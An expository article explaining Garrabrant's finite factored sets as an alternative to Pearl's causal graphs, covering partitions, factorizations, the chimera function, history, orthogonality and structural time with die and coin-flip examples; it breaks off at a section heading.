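# Finite factored sets, history and conditional orthogonality

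## Variables as partitions and the limits of causal graphs

A finite factored set is a finite set together with a way of writing it as a product of independent coordinates, or factors. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in 2021 as a substitute for the directed graphs in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Given a list of variables and their joint probabilities, Pearl's theory can in some cases be used to infer which variables come before others. Garrabrant's theory is meant to do the same without graphs. A variable's history is the set of factors it depends on, and two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. A theorem relates orthogonality to probabilistic independence.

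### Partitions of a die roll

Roll one die, and let S = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} be the set of possible outcomes. An event is any subset of S: "the roll is even" is the event {2, 4, 6}. A partition of S is a division of S into nonempty parts that do not overlap and that together make up the whole of S. Here are three:

- X = {{1, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 6}}, the parity of the roll;
- Y = {{1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}}, the pair in which the roll falls;
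- W = {{1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6}}, whether the roll falls in the top pair.

A statistician would call each of these a variable. Textbooks define a random variable as a function that assigns a value to every outcome. Grouping outcomes with the same value turns the function into a partition, and mapping each outcome to the part that contains it turns a partition back into a function. Only the names of the values are lost. If one person scores an even roll as 1 and an odd roll as 0, and another pays five dollars on even and nothing on odd, both functions give the partition X. Pearl also uses the words interchangeably. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*, he describes exhaustive and mutually exclusive propositions as "called a partition or a variable".

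A partition can be thought of as a question about the roll, with one part for each answer. Anyone who knows the pair also knows whether it is the top pair, so Y is finer than W, and W is coarser than Y. Formally, Y is finer than W when any two outcomes in the same part of Y are also in the same part of W, or equivalently, when W is a function of Y. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, writes this as W ≤ Y. Most mathematicians write the symbol the other way. Garrabrant puts the finer partition on the larger side because he thinks of a partition as an ability to tell outcomes apart, and a finer partition gives more of that ability. Neither parity nor pair is finer than the other, since knowing one does not determine the other. The finest partition of S, called the discrete partition, puts each outcome in its own part. The coarsest, called the indiscrete partition,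 has S as its only part, so it gives no information about the roll.

Two outcomes share a part of the common refinement of two partitions exactly when they share a part of each partition, so X ∨ W has the parts {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5} and {6}. The common refinement X ∨ Y is the discrete partition, because parity and pair together determine the roll. Every combination of a parity and a pair corresponds to exactly one face, which makes X and Y factors of S, a term defined in the next section.

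### Independence and conditional independence

Two events x and y are independent when P(x)P(y) = P(x∩y). If the die is fair, the roll is even with probability 1/2 and lies in {1, 2} with probability 1/3. Both happen only on a 2, which has probability 1/6, so these two events are independent. The same is true of the other five combinations of a parity with a pair, so the variables X and Y are independent.

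Conditional independence brings in a third event z. The events x and y are independent given z when

P(x∩z)P(y∩z) = P(x∩y∩z)P(z).

Dividing both sides by P(z)² gives the more familiar form of the rule, P(x|z)P(y|z) = P(x∩y|z). The undivided form still makes sense when z has probability zero, in which case both sides are zero and the rule holds trivially. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) state this convention explicitly in *Factored Space Models*.

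Let x be "even" and y be {1, 2}, and suppose we learn that the roll was at most 4, so that z = {1, 2, 3, 4}. Then P(x∩z) = P({2, 4}) = 2/6, P(y∩z) = 2/6, P(x∩y∩z) = 1/6 and P(z) = 4/6. P(x∩z) · P(y∩z) and P(x∩y∩z) · P(z) both equal 4/36, so x and y are still independent given z. Now suppose we learn only that the roll was not a six, so that z = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The first product is still 4/36, but the second is 1/6 · 5/6 = 5/36. Parity and pair are now dependent, because a roll in the top pair must be odd once six is ruled out. Much of the later machinery is for tracking this effect.

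For variables, the rule must hold for every choice of parts. For example, parity and pair are independent given W because the rule holds inside both {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}.

If Y is a function of Z, so that Y ≤ Z, then Y is independent of every variable given Z. Much of what follows relies on this special case. It holds because each part z of Z lies inside a single part y of Y. For that y, y∩z = z, and both sides of the rule equal P(x∩z)P(z). For every other part of Y, both sides are zero.

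### Causal graphs, d-separation and faithfulness

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It is called a directed acyclic graph because following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its ancestors are all the nodes from which a directed path leads to it. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) gives the standard link to probability, which is that the joint distribution equals the product, over all nodes, of the probability of each node given its parents. Missing arrows therefore force some variables to be independent of others.

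Pearl's rule for reading those independences off the graph is d-separation. Three small graphs illustrate most of the idea. In a chain X → Z → Y, such as rainfall, river level and flood damage, X and Y are dependent, but conditioning on Z blocks the connection. Once the river level is known, rainfall gives no further information about the damage. The same holds for a fork X ← Z → Y, where Z is a common cause. In a collider X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent, but conditioning on Z makes them dependent. For example, suppose a flat battery and an empty tank are independent, and either will stop a car from starting. If the car fails to start, learning that the battery is healthy makes an empty tank much more likely.

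*Supplement to Probabilistic Causation* (Hitchcock, 2010) states the rule for graphs of any size. A set of nodes Z d-separates X and Y when every path between X and Y, whichever way its arrows point, contains at least one blocking node. A node where two arrows of the path meet head to head blocks the path if neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z. Any other intermediate node blocks the path if it is in Z. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) states that the rule is sound and complete, meaning that it finds all the independences that the graph implies and no others.

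Chains and forks imply the same independences, so passive observation can't distinguish them. Colliders imply a different pattern, which Pearl's method uses to infer the direction of time. If X and Y are independent but become dependent given Z, and Z depends on each of them, the arrows must point into Z.

Arguing backwards from data to graph in this way requires an assumption called faithfulness. The Markov condition requires that every d-separation in the graph is an independence in the data. Faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the data is a d-separation in the graph. It can fail when two effects cancel, as in a case Averin and colleagues describe. With numbers added, their case could be Y = 2X + noise and Z = 3Y − 6X + noise, with independent noise terms. Each unit of X raises Z by 6 units through Y and lowers it by 6 units directly, so Z is independent of X even though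 arrows lead from X to Z by two routes. Still, this looks like a coincidence that can be ignored, since changing the coefficient from 6 to 6.1 brings the dependence back.

### Who chooses the variables?

Garrabrant has two complaints about this method. One is that the analyst has to supply the list of variables. Accounts of Pearl's theory usually emphasise the joint distribution, but the conclusions also depend heavily on this list. In the die example, an analyst who records parity and pair finds two independent variables and draws no arrow, while a colleague who records parity and the number rolled finds a strong dependence and draws one, from the same rolls. Garrabrant's own example is a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons, perhaps flawlessly, about the wrong variables. He would like to be able to infer which variables to use.

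An obvious remedy is to start from the set of outcomes and include every variable that can be defined on it, but many of these variables determine others. For the die, there are 203 variables, one for each partition of the six outcomes, and the number rolled determines the other 202. This leads to Garrabrant's other complaint, that Pearl's early theory lacks tools for inferring temporal order among variables that are "highly deterministically related", at least without data from interventions.

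Garrabrant puts this more cautiously in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 podcast interview. He says that parts of Pearl's work do allow deterministic relations, but that inference from data is much weaker in those parts. He is also unsure whether determinism is the real point of disagreement, and suggests it may instead be "variable non-realism", the view that there is nothing to a variable beyond the information in it. In a causal graph, X and an exact copy X′ can be two nodes, and one may ask which of them influences Y. Garrabrant thinks this question makes no sense because X and X′ are the same partition. This is a philosophical commitment that others can reject. For example, two thermometers that always agree are the same partition, yet someone could smash one and leave the other working.

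### The mean and the noisy reading

The complaint about determinism does not depend on that commitment, and Garrabrant and colleagues have a compact example that shows why. Take a list of quantities, say the temperatures in three rooms: 4, 6 and 8 degrees. Their mean is 6. An instrument reports the mean plus noise, and the noise adds or subtracts one degree at random, so the reading is 5 or 7. The natural graph is a chain:

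list → mean → reading

The list and the reading are independent given the mean. If the mean is 6, the reading is 5 or 7, and the probability of each is the same whether the rooms are at 4, 6 and 8 or all at 6. The graph correctly implies this independence, since the mean is in the middle of the chain and blocks it.

The mean and the reading are also independent given the full list, because the list determines the mean, and any variable the list determines is independent of everything given the list. An arrow runs directly from the mean to the reading, with no variable between them to block, so no d-separation in the graph corresponds to this independence.

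Could a cleverer graph do better? No, and the reason is short. Two nodes with an arrow between them are never d-separated, whatever one conditions on. A faithful graph could therefore have no arrow between mean and reading, which are independent given the list, and no arrow between list and reading, which are independent given the mean. That leaves the reading with no arrows at all. It would have to be independent of the temperatures, which it plainly is not. (Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the intersection axiom, a rule that d-separation obeys and probability in general does not.)

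This is a worse problem than the cancelling effects because it doesn't depend on exact parameter values. The mean is a function of the list whatever the temperatures, their probabilities or the size of the noise. So one cannot defend faithfulness here by saying that exact coincidences are rare.

Leaving out the mean gives the graph list → reading, which is faithful but no longer shows the most useful fact in the example, that the rooms affect the reading only through their mean. Summaries like the mean are common in science. The temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and the position of an object in a photograph is a function of the pixels. The same difficulty arises in work on other problems. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) lists deterministic relations as one cause of unfaithfulness, and treats near-deterministic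 ones as normal between neighbouring grid points in Earth-science data.

Some researchers have extended causal models with functional constraints. Garrabrant and colleagues object that these extensions constrain a fixed list of variables instead of counting every function of those variables as a variable too. They also object that the extensions have no comparable test for independence.

### From graphs to factored sets

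Garrabrant presented his alternative in May 2021 at a summit on abstraction. The programme and recordings are on the Topos Institute's page *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021). An edited transcript, *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), followed on 23 May. The full paper, with proofs, appeared as a preprint that September and was announced in MIRI's *September 2021 Newsletter*. The 2024 paper restates the theory in terms of random variables and compares it with graphs in more detail.

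The 2021 paper introduces its main notions by analogy with Pearl's. The row on ancestors below draws on the 2024 paper, which works out how a node's history relates to its ancestors.

| In a causal graph | In a finite factored set |
|---|---|
| the directed acyclic graph | the set with its factors |
| a node and its ancestors | the history of a variable |
| a directed path from one node to another | one history contained in another |
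| two nodes with no common ancestor | two orthogonal variables |
| d-separation | conditional orthogonality |

Garrabrant uses the comparison with causal graphs as motivation. His definitions and proofs after the introduction do not use graphs, and they begin by defining when a set of partitions is a factorization.

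## Factoring a set of four elements

On the die, parity and pair together pick out one face, and every combination of the two occurs. A set of partitions with this property is a factorization. Four elements are enough to show how it works, so let S = {0, 1, 2, 3} and take three partitions of S into two pairs:

- level: low {0, 1} or high {2, 3};
- parity: even {0, 2} or odd {1, 3};
- position: outer {0, 3} or inner {1, 2}.

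In binary, the four numbers are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Level is the first digit, parity is the second, and position records whether the two digits agree.

### The four factorizations

A partition is trivial if it has only one part. Garrabrant defines a factorization of S as a set B of nontrivial partitions such that, for every way of choosing one part from each member of B, exactly one element of S lies in all the chosen parts. The members of B are its factors, and the pair (S, B) is a factored set. For B = {level, parity} there are four choices to check, and each picks out one element:

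| | even {0, 2} | odd {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| **low {0, 1}** | 0 | 1 |
| **high {2, 3}** | 2 | 3 |

Level and position also form a grid, in which low and outer meet in 0, low and inner in 1, high and inner in 2, and high and outer in 3. Parity and position form a grid too.

The fourth factorization has the discrete partition {{0}, {1}, {2}, {3}} as its only factor. Choosing a part from it amounts to choosing an element, so the condition holds automatically. Garrabrant calls this the trivial factorization, and every set has exactly one. (The names are a little unfortunate, since the factor in a trivial factorization is the finest partition and not the trivial one.)

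S has no other factorizations. In a grid, each part of one factor contains exactly one element from each part of the other, so all the parts of a factor have the same size. Harding (2016), in *Wigner's theorem for an infinite set*, proves this and the converse, that every partition into parts of equal size belongs to some grid. A factor of S other than the discrete partition must therefore be level, parity or position. One of these alone doesn't separate every pair of elements. All three together don't form a factorization either, because the only element that is both low and even is 0, which is not inner, so no element is low, even and inner. Only the three pairs remain. The same rule shows that W, which partitions the die's faces into a part of four and a part of two, can't be a factor in any factorization.

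The partitions level and {{0, 1, 2}, {3}} do not satisfy the definition. The parts {0, 1} and {3} have an empty intersection, so choosing them picks out no element. The parts {0, 1} and {0, 1, 2} have two elements in common.

The set {level, parity, {S}} fails only because {S} is a trivial partition, which the definition excludes. Every choice of parts picks out exactly one element, since the only part of {S} is S itself and intersecting with S changes nothing. If the definition allowed {S}, adding it to any factorization would give another one, much as 2 × 3 can also be written as 1 × 2 × 3.

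### Partitions and factorizations as duals

Formally, let B be a set of nontrivial partitions of S, and let ∏B be the set of all ways to choose one part from each partition in B. Let π be the map from S to ∏B that sends each element to the parts that contain it. With level and parity, π(2) = (high, even). The set B is a factorization of S exactly when π is a bijection.

This requires π to be one-to-one, so that no two elements have the same values on every factor, and onto, so that every combination of values occurs. With level as the only factor, π is onto but not one-to-one, since 0 and 1 are both low. With level, parity and position as factors, π is one-to-one but not onto, since only four of the eight combinations occur.

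For a finite set S, it is enough to check that the common refinement of the factors is the discrete partition and that their numbers of parts multiply to the size of S. Hannan and Harding (2013) state this as a lemma in *Automorphisms of decompositions*. The first condition makes π one-to-one, and a one-to-one map between finite sets of equal size is onto.

Garrabrant also rewrites the definition of a partition to bring out a symmetry between the two ideas. Take a set X of nonempty subsets of S. Their disjoint union is the set of all pairs made of a subset in X and an element of that subset, so an element that lies in two of the subsets appears twice. Now send each pair to its element. This map is onto S if the subsets cover S, and it is one-to-one if they don't overlap. X is a partition exactly when the map is a bijection. The two definitions then match line by line:

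| Partition of S | Factorization of S |
|---|---|
| a set of subsets of S | a set of partitions of S |
| each subset is nonempty | each partition is nontrivial |
| disjoint union of the subsets | product of the partitions |
| bijection from the disjoint union to S | bijection from S to the product |

A partition expresses S as a sum, since the sizes of its parts add up to the size of S. A factorization expresses S as a product, and multiplying together the number of parts in each factor gives the size of S.

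Group theorists already had this idea under the name Cartesian decomposition. Praeger and Schneider's *Three types of inclusions of innately transitive permutation groups...* credits it to L. G. Kovács, who called it a "system of product imprimitivity". Baddeley, Praeger and Schneider's *Identifying Cartesian decompositions preserved by transitive permutation groups* explains why a set of partitions is the right way to record it. One could instead record a bijection from S to a product of other sets, but then renaming the values of a coordinate or reordering the coordinates would produce a different bijection with the same content, while the set of partitions would stay the same.

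Harding, who is interested in the foundations of quantum mechanics, distinguishes decompositions by the order of their coordinates and allows a coordinate with a single value. He therefore counts eight decompositions of a four-element set into two coordinates. Each of the three grids counts twice, and so does the trivial factorization, with the one-valued coordinate either first or second.

### Counting factorizations

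The sizes of the factors multiply to the size of S, so a set with a prime number of elements, such as five, has only the trivial factorization. When the size is a product of k primes, a factorization has at most k factors, because each factor has at least two parts.

To count the grids with m rows and n columns, we start with the (mn)! ways to write the mn elements into an m × n table. Reordering the rows or the columns leaves both partitions unchanged, so we divide by m! × n!. If m = n, swapping the rows with the columns also gives the same pair of partitions, so we also divide by 2.

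For four elements this gives 4!/(2! × 2! × 2) = 3 grids. With the trivial factorization, the total is 4.

For six elements it gives 6!/(2! × 3!) = 60 grids and a total of 61. Parity and pair on the die form one of these grids. Another way to count the grids is to start with the 10 ways to divide six elements into two triples. For each division, there are 3! = 6 ways for the other factor to pair each element of one triple with an element of the other, which gives 10 × 6 = 60.

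A set of eight elements can be arranged as a 2 × 4 grid or, in a new shape, as a 2 × 2 × 2 cube. There are 8!/(2! × 4!) = 840 such grids. The layers in each of the cube's three directions can be ordered in two ways, and the directions themselves in 3! ways, so there are 8!/(2 × 2 × 2 × 3!) = 840 cubes. Adding the trivial factorization gives 840 + 840 + 1 = 1,681 factorizations.

The general formula works in the same way. For each way to write n as a product of whole numbers greater than 1, divide n! by the factorial of every number in the product, and divide again by r! for any number that occurs r times. Then add up the results. For n = 12 the products are 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3, and the sum is 1 + 332,640 + 3,326,400 + 9,979,200 = 13,638,241. Garrabrant's table runs to size 25, and these are some of its rows:

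| Size of S | Number of factorizations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 61 |
| 8 | 1,681 |
| 9 | 5,041 |
| 10 | 15,121 |
| 12 | 13,638,241 |
| 16 | 181,880,899,201 |
| 20 | 3,379,365,788,198,401 |
| 22 | 14,079,294,028,801 |
| 23 | 1 |
| 24 | 4,454,857,103,544,668,620,801 |

The number of factorizations grows quickly but unevenly with the size of the set. A set of 22 elements has fewer factorizations than a set of 20, because the only way to split 22 into smaller factors is 2 × 11, while 20 can be split into 2 × 10, 4 × 5 or 2 × 2 × 5.

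Mathematicians use the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences to check whether anyone has studied a sequence before. Garrabrant was surprised to find that it didn't contain this one, and added it on 30 April 2021 as A338681, under the title *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (2021). He describes it there as a multiplicative analogue of the Bell numbers, which count partitions. According to the entry, for any whole number k, the terms eventually all leave remainder 1 when divided by k. For example, every number in the table after the first ends in 1, so it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 10.

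The absence of the sequence is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem, because Hannan and Harding had found both 840s eight years earlier while studying a structure from quantum logic. They had also counted the roughly 5 × 10²¹ three-by-nine grids on 27 elements, but they had not added up the factorizations of every shape.

### The chimera function

In a factored set, every combination of factor values belongs to some element, so taking some values from one element and the rest from another always gives an element. Garrabrant calls this operation the chimera function because it fuses the properties of different elements. For a set C of factors, χ_C(s, t) is the element that agrees with s on every factor in C and with t on every other factor.

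Take B = {level, parity} and C = {level}. To find χ_C(0, 3), take the level of 0, which is low, and the parity of 3, which is odd. The low odd element is 1, so χ_C(0, 3) = 1. In the other order, χ_C(3, 0) is the high even element, 2. The sixteen values are:

| level from ↓, parity from → | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
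| **3** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In general, mixing an element with itself gives that element, so the diagonal is 0, 1, 2, 3. Replacing C with the remaining factors has the same effect as swapping s and t. For example, taking parity from 0 and level from 3 is the same as taking level from 3 and parity from 0. The mixture is s if C contains every factor and t if C is empty.

When one mixes three elements in a row, the middle one drops out:

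χ_C(χ_C(s, t), r) = χ_C(s, r).

For example, χ_C(0, 3) = 1 and χ_C(1, 2) = 0, and χ_C(0, 2) is also 0. The first step took only the parity from 3, and the second step replaced it with the parity of 2.

Algebraists call operations of this kind rectangular bands. *Coarse classification of binary minimal clones* (2023) restates the standard result that every rectangular band is a product of two sets, with the operation taking the first coordinate from its first input and the second coordinate from its second. So someone with only the table of sixteen values could recover the grid. Elements with identical rows in the table, such as 0 and 1, have the same level, and elements with identical columns have the same parity.

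With more factors, each value can come from a different element. The numbers from 0 to 7, written in binary, form a cube whose factors are the three digits. Taking the first digit from 4 (100), the second from 2 (010) and the third from 1 (001) gives the mixture 7 (111). In general, g assigns an element g(b) to each factor b, and χ(g) is the element that agrees with g(b) on every factor b.

Garrabrant's Theorem 1 turns this into a test for factorizations. Let B be any set of nontrivial partitions of S, and let an assignment g pick an element g(b) for each partition b in B. A mixture of these elements is an element that lies in the same part as g(b) in every partition b. The theorem says that B is a factorization exactly when every assignment has one and only one mixture.

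Suppose first that B is a factorization, and take any assignment g. Each g(b) lies in exactly one part of b, so g selects one part from each factor. By the definition of a factorization, exactly one element lies in all of these parts. An element lies in all of them exactly when it agrees with g(b) on b for every factor b, so the mixture exists and is unique.

Now suppose that every assignment has exactly one mixture, and choose one part from each member of B. Parts are never empty, so one can pick an element g(b) from each chosen part. The mixture of these elements lies in all the chosen parts. Any other element in all of them would also agree with g(b) on every b, so it would be a second mixture, which the assumption rules out. So exactly one element lies in all the chosen parts, and B is a factorization.

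The pair that failed earlier, level and {{0, 1, 2}, {3}}, breaks both halves of the condition. No element has the same level as 0 and lies in the same part of the other partition as 3. The elements 0 and 1 have the same level and lie in the same part of the other partition, so choosing those two parts doesn't determine a single element.

The theorem also shows that two factors can never share a part. Suppose a set T were a part of both b and c. Since b is nontrivial, it has another part, disjoint from T. Combining the value of b from an element of that other part with the value of c from an element of T would give an element that lies both outside T and inside it. So level can't be combined with {{0, 1}, {2}, {3}}, because {0, 1} is a part of both.

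### Choosing a factorization

Any reason to prefer one grid on the set {0, 1, 2, 3} over another has to come from outside the set, because renaming the elements can turn one grid into another. For example, swapping the names of 2 and 3 leaves level unchanged but turns parity into position, since {0, 2} becomes {0, 3} and {1, 3} becomes {1, 2}. The grid of level and parity therefore becomes the grid of level and position. Hannan and Harding use such relabellings on finite sets of every size, where they can turn any grid into any other of the same shape.

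Mixing two elements can give different results under different factorizations. If the factors are level and parity, taking the level of 0 and the parity of 3 gives 1. If they are level and position, taking the level of 0 and the position of 3 gives 0, since 0 is the low outer element. Parity is a factor in the first factorization, but in the second it depends on both factors, since a number is even if it is low and outer, or high and inner. The trivial factorization has only one factor, so mixing 0 and 3 can only give 0 or 3.

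Knowing how the numbers arise could give a reason to prefer one grid. Suppose that two separate biased coins set the binary digits, and that each digit is 0 with probability 0.9. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 then have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Level and parity are independent, but level and position are not, because the probabilities of low and outer multiply to 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738, while the probability of both is 0.81. The same calculation, with even in place of low, shows that parity and position are not independent either. If factors have to be independent, these probabilities rule out the two grids that use position.

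The probabilities don't rule out the trivial factorization, which has only one factor and so no other factor for it to be independent of. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that every probability distribution has a model with one factor and may have many other models. Even complete knowledge of the probabilities may therefore not determine the factorization.

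## History, orthogonality and time in two coin flips

Flip a coin twice, writing 0 for tails and 1 for heads. The possible outcomes form the set S = {00, 01, 10, 11}. These are the numbers 0 to 3 in binary, so level, parity and position now have a new reading:

- X is the first flip, with parts {00, 01} and {10, 11};
- Y is the second flip, with parts {00, 10} and {01, 11};
- V is whether the flips match, with parts {00, 11} and {01, 10}.

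As before, any two of these variables form a factorization of S, so any two determine the third.

### Generating a variable

Given a factorization B, a set C of its factors generates a variable U if the values of the factors in C determine the value of U. In partition notation, this means U ≤ ⋁C, where ⋁C is the common refinement of the factors in C. Under B = {X, Y}, both {X} and {X, Y} generate X. Only {X, Y} generates V, because one flip doesn't determine whether the two match.

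Garrabrant defines generation with the chimera function, which builds χ_C(s, t) by taking the factors in C from s and the rest from t. In one of his equivalent definitions, C generates U if χ_C(s, t) always has the same value of U as s, so changing the factors outside C never changes U. For example, {X} doesn't generate V, because taking the first flip from 00 and the second from 11 gives 01, and the flips match in 00 but not in 01.

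The two definitions are equivalent. The mixture χ_C(s, t) agrees with s on every factor in C, so if C determines U, the mixture and s have the same value of U. Conversely, suppose the mixture always has the same value of U as s. If s and t agree on every factor in C, then χ_C(s, t) is t, so t has the same value of U as s.

The history of U, written h(U), is the smallest set of factors that generates U. Here are the histories of the three variables under three factorizations, with D for the discrete partition:

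| Factorization | h(X) | h(Y) | h(V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {X, Y} | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} |
| {X, V} | {X} | {X, V} | {V} |
| {D} | {D} | {D} | {D} |

V is the same partition in every row, but its history changes with the factorization. In his AXRP interview with Filan (2021), Garrabrant suggests thinking of factors as independent sources of randomness. The first row then fits two separate coin flips. The second fits flipping one coin, then using a hidden coin to decide whether to lay the second coin the same way up, so the second coin's face depends on both the first flip and the hidden coin. The third fits drawing one of four cards, each with a whole outcome printed on it.

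S has 15 partitions. Under {X, Y}, the indiscrete partition has an empty history, the histories of X and Y contain one factor each, and the histories of the other twelve contain both. One of these twelve is "both heads", which separates 11 from everything else. Someone who sees tails on the first flip doesn't need to see the second, but the second flip is still in the history. Garrabrant makes the same point to Filan about longer strings of bits, where one has to name in advance all the bits one will use.

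### Why a smallest generating set exists

"Smallest" means that the history is a subset of every other generating set, which is a stronger condition than having the fewest members. Such a set doesn't always exist for an arbitrary collection of variables. For example, X, Y and V together are not a factorization. X determines itself, and Y and V together also determine X. A smallest generating set would have to be a subset of both {X} and {Y, V}, but their only common subset is the empty set, which determines nothing about the flips.

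In a comment on Garrabrant's online version of the theory, Chris van Merwijk suggested defining generation for any set of partitions and guessed, without checking, that the intersection of two generating sets would still generate. This is true when the partitions come from a factorization, but this example shows that it can fail otherwise.

For a factorization, the proof takes two mixing steps. Suppose C and D are sets of factors that both generate U, and let s and t be any two outcomes.

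1. Let u = χ_D(s, t). Since D generates U, u has the same value of U as s.
2. Let v = χ_C(u, t). Since C generates U, v has the same value of U as u, and so the same value as s.

The outcome v agrees with s on the factors in both C and D, and with t on all the others. So v = χ_{C∩D}(s, t), and it has the same value of U as s. Since s and t were arbitrary, C ∩ D generates U.

Here is an example of the steps with three flips. Let U be the first flip, C the first and second flips, and D the first and third. Let s = 000 and t = 111. Taking the first and third flips from s and the second from t gives u = 010. Taking the first and second flips from u and the third from t gives v = 011. The second and third flips of v now come from t, and U has the same value at v as at s.

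The full set B generates every variable U, because the factors together pick out a single outcome. If B is finite, it has finitely many subsets, so we can intersect all the sets that generate U two at a time. The resulting set still generates U and is a subset of each of them, so it is the history of U.

This argument fails with infinitely many factors. Garrabrant's example to Filan was the question of whether an infinite string of bits contains finitely many ones. All the bits from the millionth onwards are enough to answer it, and so are all the bits from the billionth onwards, but no bit belongs to every such tail. The intersection of the tails is therefore empty, and the empty set isn't enough to answer the question. One could still call the intersection the history, but this would make the answer orthogonal to itself, as if it were constant. That fits Kolmogorov's zero–one law, by which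 the probability that the answer is yes is 0 or 1 when the bits are independent. Garrabrant still dislikes the definition, and he works with finite sets.

The existence of histories implies that a factor b belongs to h(U) exactly when changing b alone can change U. If b is in the history, the remaining factors don't generate U, so two outcomes can agree on all of them and still differ in U. Otherwise, the remaining factors include the whole history, so changing b has no effect on U. For example, the second flip is in the history of "both heads" because changing only that flip turns 11 into 10.

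### The laws of history

Four laws hold for any variables U and W on a nonempty finite factored set.

If U ≤ W, then h(U) ⊆ h(W), because U is a function of W and any set of factors that determines W also determines U. The converse is false because, under the factorization {X, Y}, h(X) ⊆ h(V), but knowing whether the flips match (V) doesn't determine the first flip (X).

**h(U ∨ W) = h(U) ∪ h(W).** The common refinement is finer than both variables, so by the first law its history contains both of theirs. The union of the two histories determines U and W, and therefore the refinement.

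**h(U) is empty only if U is the indiscrete partition.** Without any factor values, the outcomes can't be told apart, so only a constant variable's value can be determined.

Every factor b has history h(b) = {b}. The value of b determines b, and the empty set of factors doesn't, because a factor has at least two parts.

The second law makes histories easier to compute. Under the factorization {X, V}, for instance, it gives h(X ∨ Y) = {X} ∪ {X, V} = {X, V}, which is right because the two flips together determine the whole outcome.

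### Orthogonal variables

Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. Otherwise, Garrabrant calls them entangled. Under {X, Y}, the two flips are orthogonal, and V is entangled with each. Under {X, V}, the first flip is orthogonal to V and entangled with the second flip. Under the trivial factorization, every two nonconstant variables are entangled.

U and W are orthogonal exactly when we can split the factors into two groups and compute U from one and W from the other. The properties of orthogonality follow from those of history. If U is orthogonal to W, so is every function of U. If two variables are each orthogonal to W, so is their common refinement, because if two sets are disjoint from h(W), so is their union. A variable is orthogonal to itself only if it is constant.

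Two variables can take every combination of values without being orthogonal. All four combinations of X and V are possible, since each picks out one outcome. But under {X, Y}, changing only X, the first flip, turns 00 into 10, and the flips no longer match. Under {X, V}, changing only X keeps V fixed, so 00 becomes 11. Garrabrant describes this to Filan as a theory of intervention built into the factors, in which tampering with one of two orthogonal variables has no effect on the other.

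Two variables can be independent under a particular probability distribution without being orthogonal. When both coins are fair, X and V are statistically independent even though they share a factor under {X, Y}. Garrabrant and colleagues call orthogonality "structural independence" and exclude this case because the independence depends on the exact probabilities.

### Before and after

Garrabrant says that U is before W if h(U) ⊆ h(W), and strictly before W if h(W) also contains a factor that h(U) lacks. Under {X, Y}, each flip is strictly before V. Neither flip depends on the other, so neither is before the other, although someone tossed one of them first. Under {X, V}, the first flip and V are both strictly before the second flip. Under the trivial factorization, all three variables are before one another, but none strictly.

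One can also define this order using orthogonality alone. Garrabrant proves that U is before W exactly when every variable orthogonal to W is also orthogonal to U.

If h(U) ⊆ h(W), any history disjoint from h(W) is also disjoint from h(U). For the other direction, suppose U is not before W. Then some factor b is in h(U) but not in h(W). Treated as a variable, b has history {b}, so it is orthogonal to W but not to U.

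Under {X, Y}, for example, V is not before X, because the second flip is orthogonal to X but not to V.

Garrabrant thinks the idea behind this theorem would survive even if the rest of the framework did not. In the comments on his 2021 talk, he reads "orthogonal to W" as "useless for learning about W". On this reading, U is before W if everything useless for learning about W is also useless for learning about U. If several variables are each useless for learning about W, they are also useless for it together.

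### What kind of time is this?

In this order, every variable is before itself, and if U is before W and W is before Z, then U is before Z. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) calls the order "structural time" and treats it as a generalization of the ancestor relation in a causal graph.

Inclusion of histories doesn't measure how much later one variable is than another, so the theory has no durations. It also has no counterpart to the parents of a node in a causal graph, which Garrabrant counts as an advantage. Parents depend on a fixed list of variables, and if a variable were added between a parent and its child, the parent would become only an ancestor. He hopes that doing without parents will make it easier to extend the theory to continuous time.

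The first law of history implies, more strangely, that every function of a variable is before that variable. Van Merwijk, commenting on Garrabrant's online version, considers a computer that always computes a fixed function of its input. The output appears after the input in clock time, but because the input determines the output, the output is before the input in the theory. Van Merwijk was inclined to accept this as a feature of the theory.

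In a comment on Garrabrant's talk, cousin_it pressed the point with an example. Ten envelopes contain independent numbers. Bob opens all ten and then tells Alice what was in three of them. Alice's knowledge depends on three factors and Bob's on ten, so hers is strictly before his, even though she got it from him. This ordering would be the same if Alice had opened her three envelopes first and told Bob.

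Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was one reason he talks about time rather than causality. In his view, the information Alice has is before the information Bob has, and a variable is only its information. The researcher Paul Christiano added that the result depends on Alice never making a mistake. If she can mishear Bob, her belief also depends on whatever causes the mishearing. Bob's knowledge doesn't depend on that extra factor, so her belief is no longer before his.

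When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y, Garrabrant replied, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He then listed several reasons for the name, including the theorem about orthogonality and the results in the Game of Life. The envelopes suggest a modest reading, in which "X is before Y" means that X depends on no sources that Y doesn't also depend on. This order matches the order in time when later events draw on more and more sources, but it can differ when someone summarizes, forgets or passes on only part of what they know.

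### Blue, green and grue

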